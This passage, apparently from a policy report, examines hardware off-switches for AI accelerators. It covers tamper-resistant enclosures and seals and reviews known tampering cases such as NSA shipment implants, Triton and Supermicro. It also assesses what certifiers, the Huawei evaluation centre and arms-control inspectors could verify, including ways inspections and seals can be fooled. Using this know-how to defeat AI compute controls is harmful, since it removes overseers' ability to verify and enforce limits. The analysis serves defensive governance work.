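On 12 November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR series, chips with a built-in tamper-responsive barrier. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the company's announcement, describes a second piece of silicon bonded to the main one and covering its entire back. Sensors in the second piece detect physical attacks, and the chip won't start if somebody has removed or tampered with that piece. The series also has improved detectors for voltage disturbances and supports two digital signature methods intended to resist quantum computers.

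AMD calls the protection an industry first and says it avoids the cost and complexity of custom designs. Customers who need this kind of security now often build their own enclosures. Outside researchers can't test the protection yet, because AMD expects to supply the first samples in the second half of 2027. It expects to start production in the first half of 2028.

The series is for embedded systems, such as network equipment and defence electronics, not for training large AI models. Its fastest chip performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of Petrie and Aarne's figure for the H100. They would like a guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, so this chip would probably be more than fast enough.

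The barrier would not protect against a Trojan already in the main chip. It might make one harder to find, because the infrared cameras that Huang used image the chip through its back. An inspector could photograph the main chip before the second piece goes on, but would then have to trust whoever joins the two.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A Blackwell accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 produces about 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well to let that heat out. A larger enclosure could contain the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid has to get through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

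Repairs are another difficulty, because nobody should open a secure enclosure after it is closed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. That is at most about 360 hardware interruptions, equivalent to roughly 11 a year for a rack of 72 accelerators. Many would not require opening the rack, but operators of a sealed rack would still need a plan for those that did.

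An operator could put spare accelerators in each enclosure and leave the broken ones inside. If each of those interruptions had permanently disabled an accelerator, Meta would have lost about 15 per cent of them in a year. The real loss would presumably be much lower, since many faults are temporary or affect other parts. Petrie and Aarne note that spares are easier to use in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, where central switches connect the accelerators, than in a grid such as Google's, where one failure disrupts the routes between other accelerators.

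Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator closely. But an attacker who gets into one can reach all the accelerators inside. Each repair also gives the owner a legitimate reason to open the enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne want procedures that stop people from using maintenance to disguise tampering.

False alarms would be expensive if they made an enclosure destroy its contents. Suppose each enclosure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm every year. With 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, the operator would lose about 100 a year. With one enclosure per rack of 72, the expected loss would be the same, but the operator would lose one or two whole racks a year. Frequent false alarms would also let a cheat blame a real intrusion on faulty sensors.

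Seals can raise false alarms too. White and colleagues built a prototype seal for nuclear facilities. Its contents turn black if air gets in. Of the 83 seals they assembled for testing, five (6 per cent) changed colour by accident, one straight away and four when the team inserted the wires. The seals darkened noticeably within four days at 55°C, and after three or four months at room temperature some were dark enough to look tampered with. The team traced the ageing to the soft plugs around the wires. These results come from one experimental design that was not in routine use, but a seal for an AI rack would need to stay readable in a warm place for years.

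Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready to deploy in one to three years. They want the project to include outside teams who try to defeat the seals, and given the Los Alamos results, nobody should rely on the seals before those teams have tested them.

### An inspector at installation

An inspector who is present when the owner installs the accelerators can combine evidence that is weak separately. Before anyone closes the enclosure, the inspector can compare each device's identity number and public key with the factory's lists. A challenge sent over a short cable, with a time limit for the reply, provides some assurance that the key is in that device and not in another building. The inspector can also trace the cables to check that no connection bypasses the guarantee processor, and then apply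 the seals personally.

The IAEA's newer seal supports a similar routine. According to the IAEA, inspectors can check it on site against reference photographs, and the seal reader automatically records who attached the seal, where and when. For an AI data centre, that record could also include the device keys, so a later inspector could check whether the same device was still behind the same seal.

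The inspector can't see inside a chip and so would not notice a Trojan. The inspector also can't tell whether anyone tampered with the devices on the way from the factory, unless the crates arrive with intact seals or the devices have had working tamper sensors throughout. If an owner reports some accelerators lost, seals on the remaining ones can't show where the missing ones went. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that tampers with its chips to choose only a few that it could plausibly report as lost or unavailable for inspection, so the inspector needs a complete count as well as intact seals.

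Nuclear inspections also give an idea of the workload. According to slides from a 2021 American Nuclear Society meeting, 24,800 IAEA seals were in place worldwide. Sealing every accelerator in a single data centre of 100,000 would take about four times as many. Sealing racks of 72 instead would take only about 1,400, but inspectors would have to reseal a rack whenever someone opened it to repair one accelerator.

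## Reported cases of tampering and what was established

A regulator deciding how much inspection an off-switch needs would want to know how often people have tampered with hardware before it reached users. Few cases have been publicly reported, and some of the best known rest on very little evidence.

### Equipment opened in transit

The clearest evidence of tampering during delivery comes from US National Security Agency (NSA) documents that Edward Snowden took and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014). In one of them, from 2010, an NSA manager explains how the agency intercepted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets abroad. Staff took the equipment to a secret location, installed implants that would connect back to the agency, repackaged it and sent it on. The manager called these "some of the most productive operations" in the unit.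 A photograph shows staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, a maker of network equipment.

The NSA would not comment on specific operations. Cisco said it did not help governments weaken its products, and its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama to object. The following year, The Register reported in *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) that Cisco was shipping equipment for some customers to unrelated addresses, so that an interceptor could not tell who it was for. John Stewart, the company's security chief, said Cisco had looked for spy chips in its routers and found none, but did not know what one would look like.

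The NSA's practice of adding implants to equipment can be treated as confirmed for most purposes, because the agency described it in its own document and nobody has shown that document to be a forgery. The document doesn't give the number of devices the NSA altered, and no outside laboratory has published an examination of one. The NSA added its implants after the equipment had left the factory, so these operations are not evidence of sabotage at a foundry.

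Someone may also have opened finished AI servers before they reached the buyer. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments to catch smugglers. In one 2024 case, according to two people in the server trade, trackers were on the boxes, in the packaging and inside the Dell servers themselves. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, Super Micro declined to comment, and Nvidia said it did not install secret trackers in its products. The report remains unconfirmed, and a tracker doesn't change what a chip computes.

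### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017, attackers used malware to tamper with Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detect dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut down the plant if the ordinary control system fails to. The security company FireEye described the malware, which it named Triton, in December of that year.

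The attackers got into the plant's network, reached a workstation that engineers used for the safety system, and put their own code on the controllers. According to FireEye, the controllers' redundant processors compared their code, the check failed, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. The owner then investigated and found the malware. FireEye thought the attackers had wanted to be able to cause physical damage and had caused the shutdown by accident.

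Schneider Electric confirmed that the malware had exploited a flaw in an older version of the controllers' firmware. In 2020, the United States imposed sanctions on a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack, and Russia's ambassador rejected the accusation. US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of the institute in 2022. The employee has not stood trial, so no court has tested the claim about who was responsible.

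The Triton attackers broke into equipment that was already running, and nobody has suggested that a supplier had altered the chips. The case is still relevant to off-switches because it shows that an attacker may disable a safety mechanism through the network, without access to the factory. The comparison between redundant processors also did in practice what Petrie and Aarne want several guarantee processors to do, although an attacker who had put identical code on all of them might have passed the check.

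### Counterfeit parts in military systems

Counterfeits are the best-documented way for unapproved components to reach critical equipment. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's 2012 report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. Some were in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter and the cockpit displays of cargo planes. The committee traced more than 100 cases back through the supply chain, and over 70 per cent led to China.

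The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, tested the market that year by posing as a fictitious company and buying parts through online trading platforms. None of the 16 parts it received was legitimate. Twelve were suspected counterfeits, and vendors supplied the other four in response to orders for part numbers that did not exist. The auditors had asked for rare, discontinued or nonexistent parts, so the result does not mean that all parts on those platforms are fake.

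In 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which ended up in systems supporting fighter jets.

Counterfeiters and saboteurs have different aims. A counterfeiter wants to make money, so the part only has to look genuine and work until the sale goes through. Many counterfeits are old chips with new markings, which may fail at any time without benefiting anyone. A saboteur needs a component that works perfectly until a particular moment, and may spend a great deal on one operation. Counterfeits are also common enough for buyers to learn the signs, such as sanded surfaces or impossible dates. A saboteur with access to the real production line would leave none of these signs.

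Counterfeiting for profit can involve the same methods as malicious tampering. In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches whose owner had become suspicious when a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had bypassed the start-up checks that are supposed to confirm that a switch is genuine, purely to make money. F-Secure found no back door, but anyone who could bypass those checks could presumably have added something more harmful.

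These findings apply more to old parts than to accelerators. Military buyers often need components that went out of production years ago, so they buy them from brokers. A new accelerator normally comes through the designer's own distribution network, which is harder for a counterfeiter to enter. The risk may grow as the hardware ages, particularly for the older chips that some researchers want to use in trusted components.

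### The undocumented function in an Actel chip

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported finding a back door in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that Actel sold to military and civilian customers. Their paper, *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, described an undocumented function that gave access to parts of the chip its maker had said were protected. Using the function required a secret key, which the researchers had extracted. News reports and online discussions soon blamed China.

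The researchers believed that Actel itself had put the function in the chip. Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued in *Bogus story* (2012) that it was probably a leftover testing and debugging feature of the kind manufacturers commonly include in their products.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature that would let someone get around a customer's security. It acknowledged an internal test facility but said it was disabled in all shipped chips and could be used only with the customer's passcode. The company also complained that the researchers had not given it enough detail to check their claims.

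Both sides accept that the chip contained functions its documentation didn't describe. They disagree about how much an attacker could do with them and whether "backdoor" is a fair name. Nobody has shown that a foundry or a foreign government inserted anything. I don't expect a closer look at the silicon to settle whether the functions were meant as a backdoor, because the same circuit can be a test port or a deliberate backdoor.

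### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley of Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*. They reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. They said 17 unnamed sources had confirmed either the hardware tampering or other parts of the story, but they did not produce an altered board.

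Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware expert named in the article, said afterwards that he had told the reporters how such an attack might work in theory, and that he was uneasy about how closely the story matched his account. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello, to test a sample of its boards, including versions described in the article, and announced in December that the firm had found no malicious hardware. This is reasonable evidence against widespread tampering, but weaker evidence against tampering aimed at a few customers, because a sample can miss a small number of altered boards.

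Bloomberg stood by the story and returned to it in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*. Robertson and Riley reported that the Pentagon had found in 2010 that servers were sending data to China, that a 2014 intrusion at Intel had involved a Supermicro update site, and that the FBI had warned about added chips on Supermicro boards. They said they had spoken to more than 50 people, a few of whom spoke on the record. Mike Janke, an investor, said two companies he advised had received FBI briefings about added chips. Supermicro called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations", and the NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon episode.

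The second article made it more plausible that US investigators had been worried about Supermicro, but it mixed reports of altered hardware with reports of compromised software, a far more ordinary problem. More than eight years after the first report, nobody has publicly produced one of the boards for independent laboratories to examine. The hardware claim is therefore disputed and unproven. Even if true, it describes chips added to a circuit board during assembly, not a Trojan inside a chip.

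Supermicro's shares fell about 40 per cent on the day of the first article, two months before the company could announce its test results.

### Rare, or rarely found?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry inserting a Trojan into a commercial chip. The nearest claims are rumours. For example, Sally Adee's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) reported speculation that a hidden function in commercial chips had disabled a Syrian radar before an Israeli air strike in 2007, but nobody has published evidence from the radar.

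One explanation is that such attacks are rare. A foundry caught tampering could lose most of its customers, and it can't withdraw an altered chip the way an attacker can delete malware. The attacker must also prepare months or years ahead, often without knowing where the chip will go. The NSA's interceptions and Triton show that capable attackers had cheaper and more precise methods.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone finds these attacks. Few buyers take chips apart, and the Bochum experiments showed that even those who do may not recognise a well-chosen change. A company or intelligence agency that did find a Trojan might not disclose it.

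The absence of publicly confirmed attacks of this kind is weak evidence about how many have occurred, because nobody has good estimates of how likely an attack is to be confirmed. If there have been N attacks and each has an independent probability p of public confirmation, the chance that none has been confirmed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Two examples with invented percentages show how much the result depends on p. If half of all attacks came to light, five attacks would have only a 3 per cent chance of all staying secret. But if someone closely examined one altered design in 100, recognised the change half the time and published one discovery in five, p would be 1 in 1,000, and there could have been about 690 attacks with an even chance that the public would know of none.

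Crypto AG is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. In 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought this Swiss maker of cipher machines in 1970 and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership later that year. Journalists had published suspicions in the 1990s, but the company denied them and they remained unproven for about 25 years. The machines were sabotaged by their designer rather than by a foundry, but the case shows that governments will corrupt a supplier and can keep it secret for decades.

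Few cases of tampering with ordinary commercial chips have been established, probably mainly because attackers have easier options and so rarely try it. This should reassure a regulator only a little, because disabling a mandatory off-switch might bring an attacker billions of dollars or a military advantage, and few past chips were such attractive targets.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and that it demanded an explanation and supporting documents. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

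The regulator's notice relied on a view it attributed to American AI experts, that Nvidia's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies" (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). It presented no altered chip or test result. CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported the accusation. Even the Chinese experts who defended the summons in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025) spoke of the harm to Nvidia if the risks were "validated".

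The location-tracking half of the accusation is more plausible than the remote-shutdown half. Nvidia's newer accelerators have keys that can support location checks, and Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built optional software to do this. If Ansari was right that hardware off-switches still had no working prototypes in 2026, remote shutdown was not yet a mature technology. The claim that the H20 contains a hidden off-switch is unsupported, though a secret mechanism would not appear in Ansari's review.

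Nvidia denied the allegations the same day. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it is not evidence about what is in the H20. In August, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "put to rest" the question, and that he hoped its answer to Beijing would be sufficient.

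On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that China's public questions had discouraged customers from buying the chip, and that it would answer any further questions. By August, Nvidia was assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

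The accusation does not explain all of that loss. US export controls had restricted what Nvidia could sell, and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so it had a commercial reason to encourage doubts. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the dispute as an early example of the backlash that built-in controls can provoke. Since nobody has shown that the H20 had such a control, the dispute is better evidence that suspicion alone can provoke a backlash.

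Nvidia's 2025 statement distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls, but location reporting is no longer optional for some cloud firms. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for proving where each chip is. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, and the US Commerce Department's audits draw on its records. This is an open requirement, not a back door, and it is not evidence about the H20. Still, a foreign government that already suspected Nvidia is unlikely to find the change reassuring.

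Neither side can easily settle the original question. To prove its denial, Nvidia would have to show that the function is absent from the whole chip and its firmware, and that the chips it delivered match the design it disclosed. Opening the design to Chinese inspectors would expose its trade secrets and still leave room for doubt. The Chinese regulator could prove its accusation by finding the function, but a laboratory search that found nothing would not clear Nvidia. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes the burden of proof as falling on the company, so in practice China could act on the suspicion without resolving it.

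## What certifiers and inspectors have been able to assure

Most regulators and buyers will never take a chip apart themselves. They will rely on a certificate, an accreditation or an inspector's report, so they need to know what its issuer examined.

### What a certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. A manufacturer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which reads the design documents and source code, runs the device's cryptographic functions on test data and, at the standard's higher security levels, attacks the enclosure. The laboratory sends its results to a programme that NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme issues a certificate for a particular hardware version running a particular firmware version.

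Common Criteria, an international scheme, covers a wider range of products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists what the product protects, the threats it should resist and the assumptions made about its surroundings. An evaluator checks the product against that document at one of seven levels of thoroughness. For security chips such as those in passports and bank cards, evaluators also attack samples in a laboratory and visit the design and manufacturing sites.

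Under both schemes, the laboratory examines a design and a few samples. The main link between those samples and the delivered units is the version number, backed by the manufacturer's procedures for controlling changes and deliveries. Checking these procedures helps prevent mix-ups and makes it harder for outsiders to interfere. But a dishonest manufacturer could send the laboratory unaltered samples and ship altered chips under the same version number. Neither scheme requires anyone to compare delivered chips with the layout under a microscope. A security target can also include the assumption that the factory is trustworthy, which puts a hostile foundry outside the evaluation.

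Certification has missed accidental faults in delivered units. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (Bernstein, Chang et al., 2013) examined more than two million public keys from smart cards that Taiwan's government issued to citizens. The cards were advertised as having passed FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. Some cards' random number generators had malfunctioned, and the researchers could work out 184 of the private keys. That is about one key in 11,000, so a laboratory that generated 100 keys would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing a bad one.

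Evaluators can also miss a weakness that every sample has. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab extracted a private key from a widely used type of Infineon security chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. According to NinjaLab, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The attack requires physical access and specialised equipment, but a data-centre owner could have both and use the copied key to fake attestations.

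A certificate is reasonable evidence that competent people looked for ordinary mistakes in a design, but much weaker evidence that a supplier hasn't tampered with the hardware if that supplier knows what the laboratory will test and controls which samples it receives.

### Accredited factories

A certifier can also assess the factory. In 2004, the US Department of Defense began its Trusted Foundry programme, with IBM as the source of advanced chips. The Department's Defense Microelectronics Activity accredits companies that design, manufacture, package and test chips. It looks at who owns the company, whether the staff have security clearances, and how the company protects designs and tracks chips. If a chip passes only through accredited companies, its buyer has a documented chain of custody.

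Accreditation covers stages that product certificates mostly leave out, but it assesses people and procedures and doesn't include taking chips apart to look for Trojans. A cleared employee can still be disloyal. Later US law also focuses on the supplier. Siemens' *Security throughout the semiconductor lifecycle* describes a requirement for defence chips to meet trusted supply-chain standards from January 2023, which cover where the chips are made and who owns the company.

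The programme has also struggled to keep up with chip manufacturing. In 2015, IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment company. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018, leaving 12 nanometres as its most advanced node, so it can't make current AI accelerators. In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand secure production of more advanced chips for defence, but military orders are small compared with the demand for accelerators.

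By 2020, Pentagon technology officials were arguing for a "zero trust" approach, in which the buyer checks a chip regardless of who made it. This avoids depending on a few factories, but it requires inspection methods that nobody has yet shown to work on a whole accelerator. Accreditation is more useful for a separate licence-checking chip, which an accredited factory could make with old equipment, but it would still mainly reassure the United States and its allies. A Chinese regulator might distrust a factory staffed by people with US security clearances.

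### Britain's Huawei centre

In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the Huawei equipment in Britain's phone and internet networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, later led the technical oversight. From 2014, an Oversight Board reported on the centre to the National Security Adviser. The head of the government's cyber security work chaired the Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

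The centre had unusually good access, of a kind few chip designers have given a foreign government. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, test the equipment and build copies of the operators' networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report also describes a meeting in Shanghai at which NCSC officials chose a software component and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it.

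Huawei owned and funded the centre, which raised doubts about its independence. All staff therefore needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the arrangements every year. The audits found no major concerns, but the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* says that the auditors did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement was suitable. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* adds that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

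The centre grew from 30 staff at the time of the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* to 39 at the end of 2020. Recruitment was difficult because candidates needed both rare skills and the clearance. Between April and December 2015, 359 applications led to nine acceptances, and one of the nine withdrew before starting. In 2019, the centre completed 42 product evaluations, roughly one per employee. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

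### Whether the reviewed code was the code in use

Equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler produces from source code. Reviewing the source code is informative only if the binary in the network came from that code. To check this, the inspectors compile the code themselves and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. The two don't have to be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences. The Board called this test binary equivalence.

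The centre first tried the test in 2011 and could not complete it. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised to send all the code. Every package it resent contained more code than the original, so the inspectors had spent years reviewing incomplete code.

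The complete code still didn't reliably produce the same binary. Some of Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some compilers could give different results from the same input. The inspectors and Huawei started with four products and matched one, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, however, because it depended on software that the operators' networks didn't have. By the end of 2019, the centre had matched eight product builds, but only through a special project, not through Huawei's normal process.

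The Oversight Board gave weaker assurances as the centre learned more. Its *1st Annual Report* (2015) and its 2016 and 2017 reports all said that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". The next three reports offered only "limited assurance".

| Annual report | Overall conclusion | Progress in matching code to equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | The first attempt, in 2011, had failed |
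| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Huawei had supplied incomplete code, and its builds were not repeatable |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | One product matched, but no operator had installed that version |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | Checks on the other pilot products were unfinished |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | Eight product builds matched |
| 2021 | No overall level in the summary | Progress met expectations, with eight product builds satisfying the test |

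The first three conclusions were therefore favourable even though the inspectors had not shown that they were reviewing the right code. The lower rating in 2018 reflected what they had discovered about Huawei's engineering and doesn't show that the equipment had got worse. The NCSC said the discoveries were a sign that the arrangement was working. That is fair, but anyone who read only the headline conclusions in 2015 or 2016 would have been too confident.

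Even a successful match would not have shown that the equipment was safe. The 2019 report states that proving a binary was built from particular source code gives no assurance about that code's quality or security.

### What the inspectors found

In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One version of Huawei's 4G base-station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A later version of the software had only six copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating to 2006.

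The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, so it did not rule out back doors in the products. Poor code also makes sabotage harder to detect, because a deliberate flaw can look like one more mistake among hundreds.

Huawei said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that it took the concerns very seriously, and pointed to a programme, with an initial budget of $2 billion, to improve its software engineering. The Board regarded this as a budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. In 2020, Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported, but the Board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software engineering and security. Reporting flaws helped remove them but did not make Huawei much less likely to produce new ones.

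Most of this work concerned software. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, the company began replacing American components with ones from other designers, which made ten years of experience less useful for judging new equipment. The Board warned that the centre would have to put more effort into analysing hardware, and so might be able to examine fewer products. After further US restrictions in 2020, the NCSC doubted that it could provide enough assurance for some new products and advised operators to stop buying them. The government decided that operators should remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

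City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had not published an annual report on the centre since 2021, though the work in Banbury continued. Britain has since sought wider powers to exclude suppliers, which a government can do without proving that any product contains a back door. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ministers proposed powers to make companies in critical sectors, including data centres, stop using a supplier's products. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly.

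The Huawei case should lower expectations of what inspectors can assure about AI chips. Software is easier to check in one respect, since inspectors can copy a program and compare every bit without damaging it, which they can't do with a chip. But Huawei's build process was exceptionally disorderly, and the NCSC considered matching source code to binaries normal in well-managed software development. A small licence-checking circuit would also be much simpler than a base station. Regulators that want to inspect one should require traceable records from the start of the design, since adding them later took Huawei years.

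### One device that two rivals must trust

Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. Radiation measurements can show this, but they can also reveal how the warhead works, so the host country won't let the inspectors see them. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the detailed measurement and shows only a green or red light.

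The host fears that the device will record or transmit secrets, while the inspectors fear that it will show a green light whatever is in the container. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors have to establish that it is honest. If the inspectors bring it, the host will want to examine it and could alter it in the process. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host is unlikely to let it leave the country, so the inspectors can't take it apart afterwards.

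The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this problem in 2007 and jointly designed an information barrier. In June 2009, they held an exercise in Norway in which Norwegians played a country dismantling a nuclear weapon and Britons played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Joint design lets both sides understand every component and argue about it before anything sensitive is at stake. But these were friendly countries practising a procedure, so the exercise is only weak evidence of how well joint design would expose a determined saboteur.

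Joint design doesn't prove that the devices built match the agreed design, but random selection can help check this. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors draw lots to choose one for the measurement and four others to take home and dismantle. The host cheats successfully only if the device used for the measurement is altered and the four dismantled ones are clean. If the inspectors recognise every alteration, altering all ten devices guarantees discovery, and the host's best choice is to alter two, which succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

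This works well because the inspectors need only one good device, whereas a data centre may need thousands of good chips. It also depends on recognising an alteration, so arms-control researchers prefer very simple electronics. In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its circuit from photographs.

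Kütt and Glaser also argue that nobody in the 1970s would have put a back door in the 6502 to defeat a future warhead inspection. This addresses the problem of a hostile factory, provided that inspectors can confirm the chips are that old. The same argument doesn't quite work for AI safety hardware, because modern cryptography would be slow on a 1975 processor and the hardware has to connect to a modern accelerator. But one of Petrie's licence-checking circuits would have only about 11 times as many transistors as a 6502, while an H100 has about 23 million times as many. Two rival countries could therefore realistically study the circuit together, but not the accelerator.

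### Who checks the inspector?

A buyer who can't examine a chip has to trust someone who claims to have examined it. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes that Flashbots published after a workshop, explores how to justify that trust. The participants wanted an arrangement that didn't depend on the manufacturer's honesty. They didn't find one, but they identified several reasons why it is difficult.

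The chips' owner may be part of the deception. A careful buyer could purchase extra chips and dismantle them, which might satisfy that buyer but not anyone else who relies on the chips. Under an AI treaty, a data-centre owner and a chip manufacturer from the same country might both want the off-switch to fail. If they ran the inspection together, a foreign government would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

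Destructive inspection uses up the evidence. An inspector who reports a Trojan may have only photographs and fragments as proof, and if the inspector reports that the chip was clean, nobody else can examine it to check. The workshop participants considered stopping halfway and keeping the rest of the chip. But a chip usually proves its identity with a secret key, which it may no longer be able to use once it is half-dismantled. They suggested physical watermarks as another way to identify the remains, but didn't work out the details.

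How easily a false accusation of tampering can be exposed depends on how many chips were allegedly altered. If the foundry was accused of changing the masks for a whole production run, a second laboratory could check fairly easily by opening another chip from the run and looking in the same place. If the foundry altered only 1 per cent of the chips, the second laboratory would have to open 69 for an even chance of finding another altered one. If it altered a single chip, the dispute might never be settled. A regulator should therefore have rival laboratories present when the first chip is opened. The notes similarly suggest public analysis, much like a vote recount.

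An inspector may also be lazy, incompetent or corrupt. To guard against this, the workshop participants proposed hiding deliberately altered chips in the sample. The manufacturer would commit to a secret list of these decoys beforehand and reveal it after the inspectors had reported. An inspector who recognises only half of all altered chips would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all of ten decoys, so missed decoys would soon expose poor work. The participants also suggested letting whistleblowers pay a deposit to nominate suspicious chips for analysis.

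Decoys have drawbacks. The manufacturer would have to make altered chips on purpose, which gives it an excuse for having that capability, and a decoy might end up in a real machine. The participants were also unsure what should happen if an inspector misses a decoy or flags a chip that isn't a listed decoy. Altering the design file instead of the chips, as in the Bochum experiment, is cheaper. A regulator could then test inspectors without anyone manufacturing a sabotaged chip, as long as someone the inspectors can't influence keeps the correct file. Both methods measure only how well inspectors find the kinds of changes that the test's designers thought to include.

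No single technique is sufficient, so Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several in tiers, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. For AI safety hardware, the device that signs everyone's licences would presumably be in the top tier, while ordinary accelerators might need only random sampling.

Tiers help a regulator spend a limited inspection budget, but they don't strengthen a weak method. Combining methods also adds less protection than it seems to if the methods share a weakness, such as reliance on the same design file.

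Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party checks and data-sharing methods that protect companies' secrets. Neutral inspectors would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a manufacturer pays its own laboratory. But neutrality is hard to establish. Crypto AG, for example, was based in neutral Switzerland. A joint team of rivals may be more credible than a neutral inspector, because each side has a reason to expose the other's cheating. The rivals would still have to agree on what counts as a suspicious finding before anyone opened a chip.

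### Checks on where chips are

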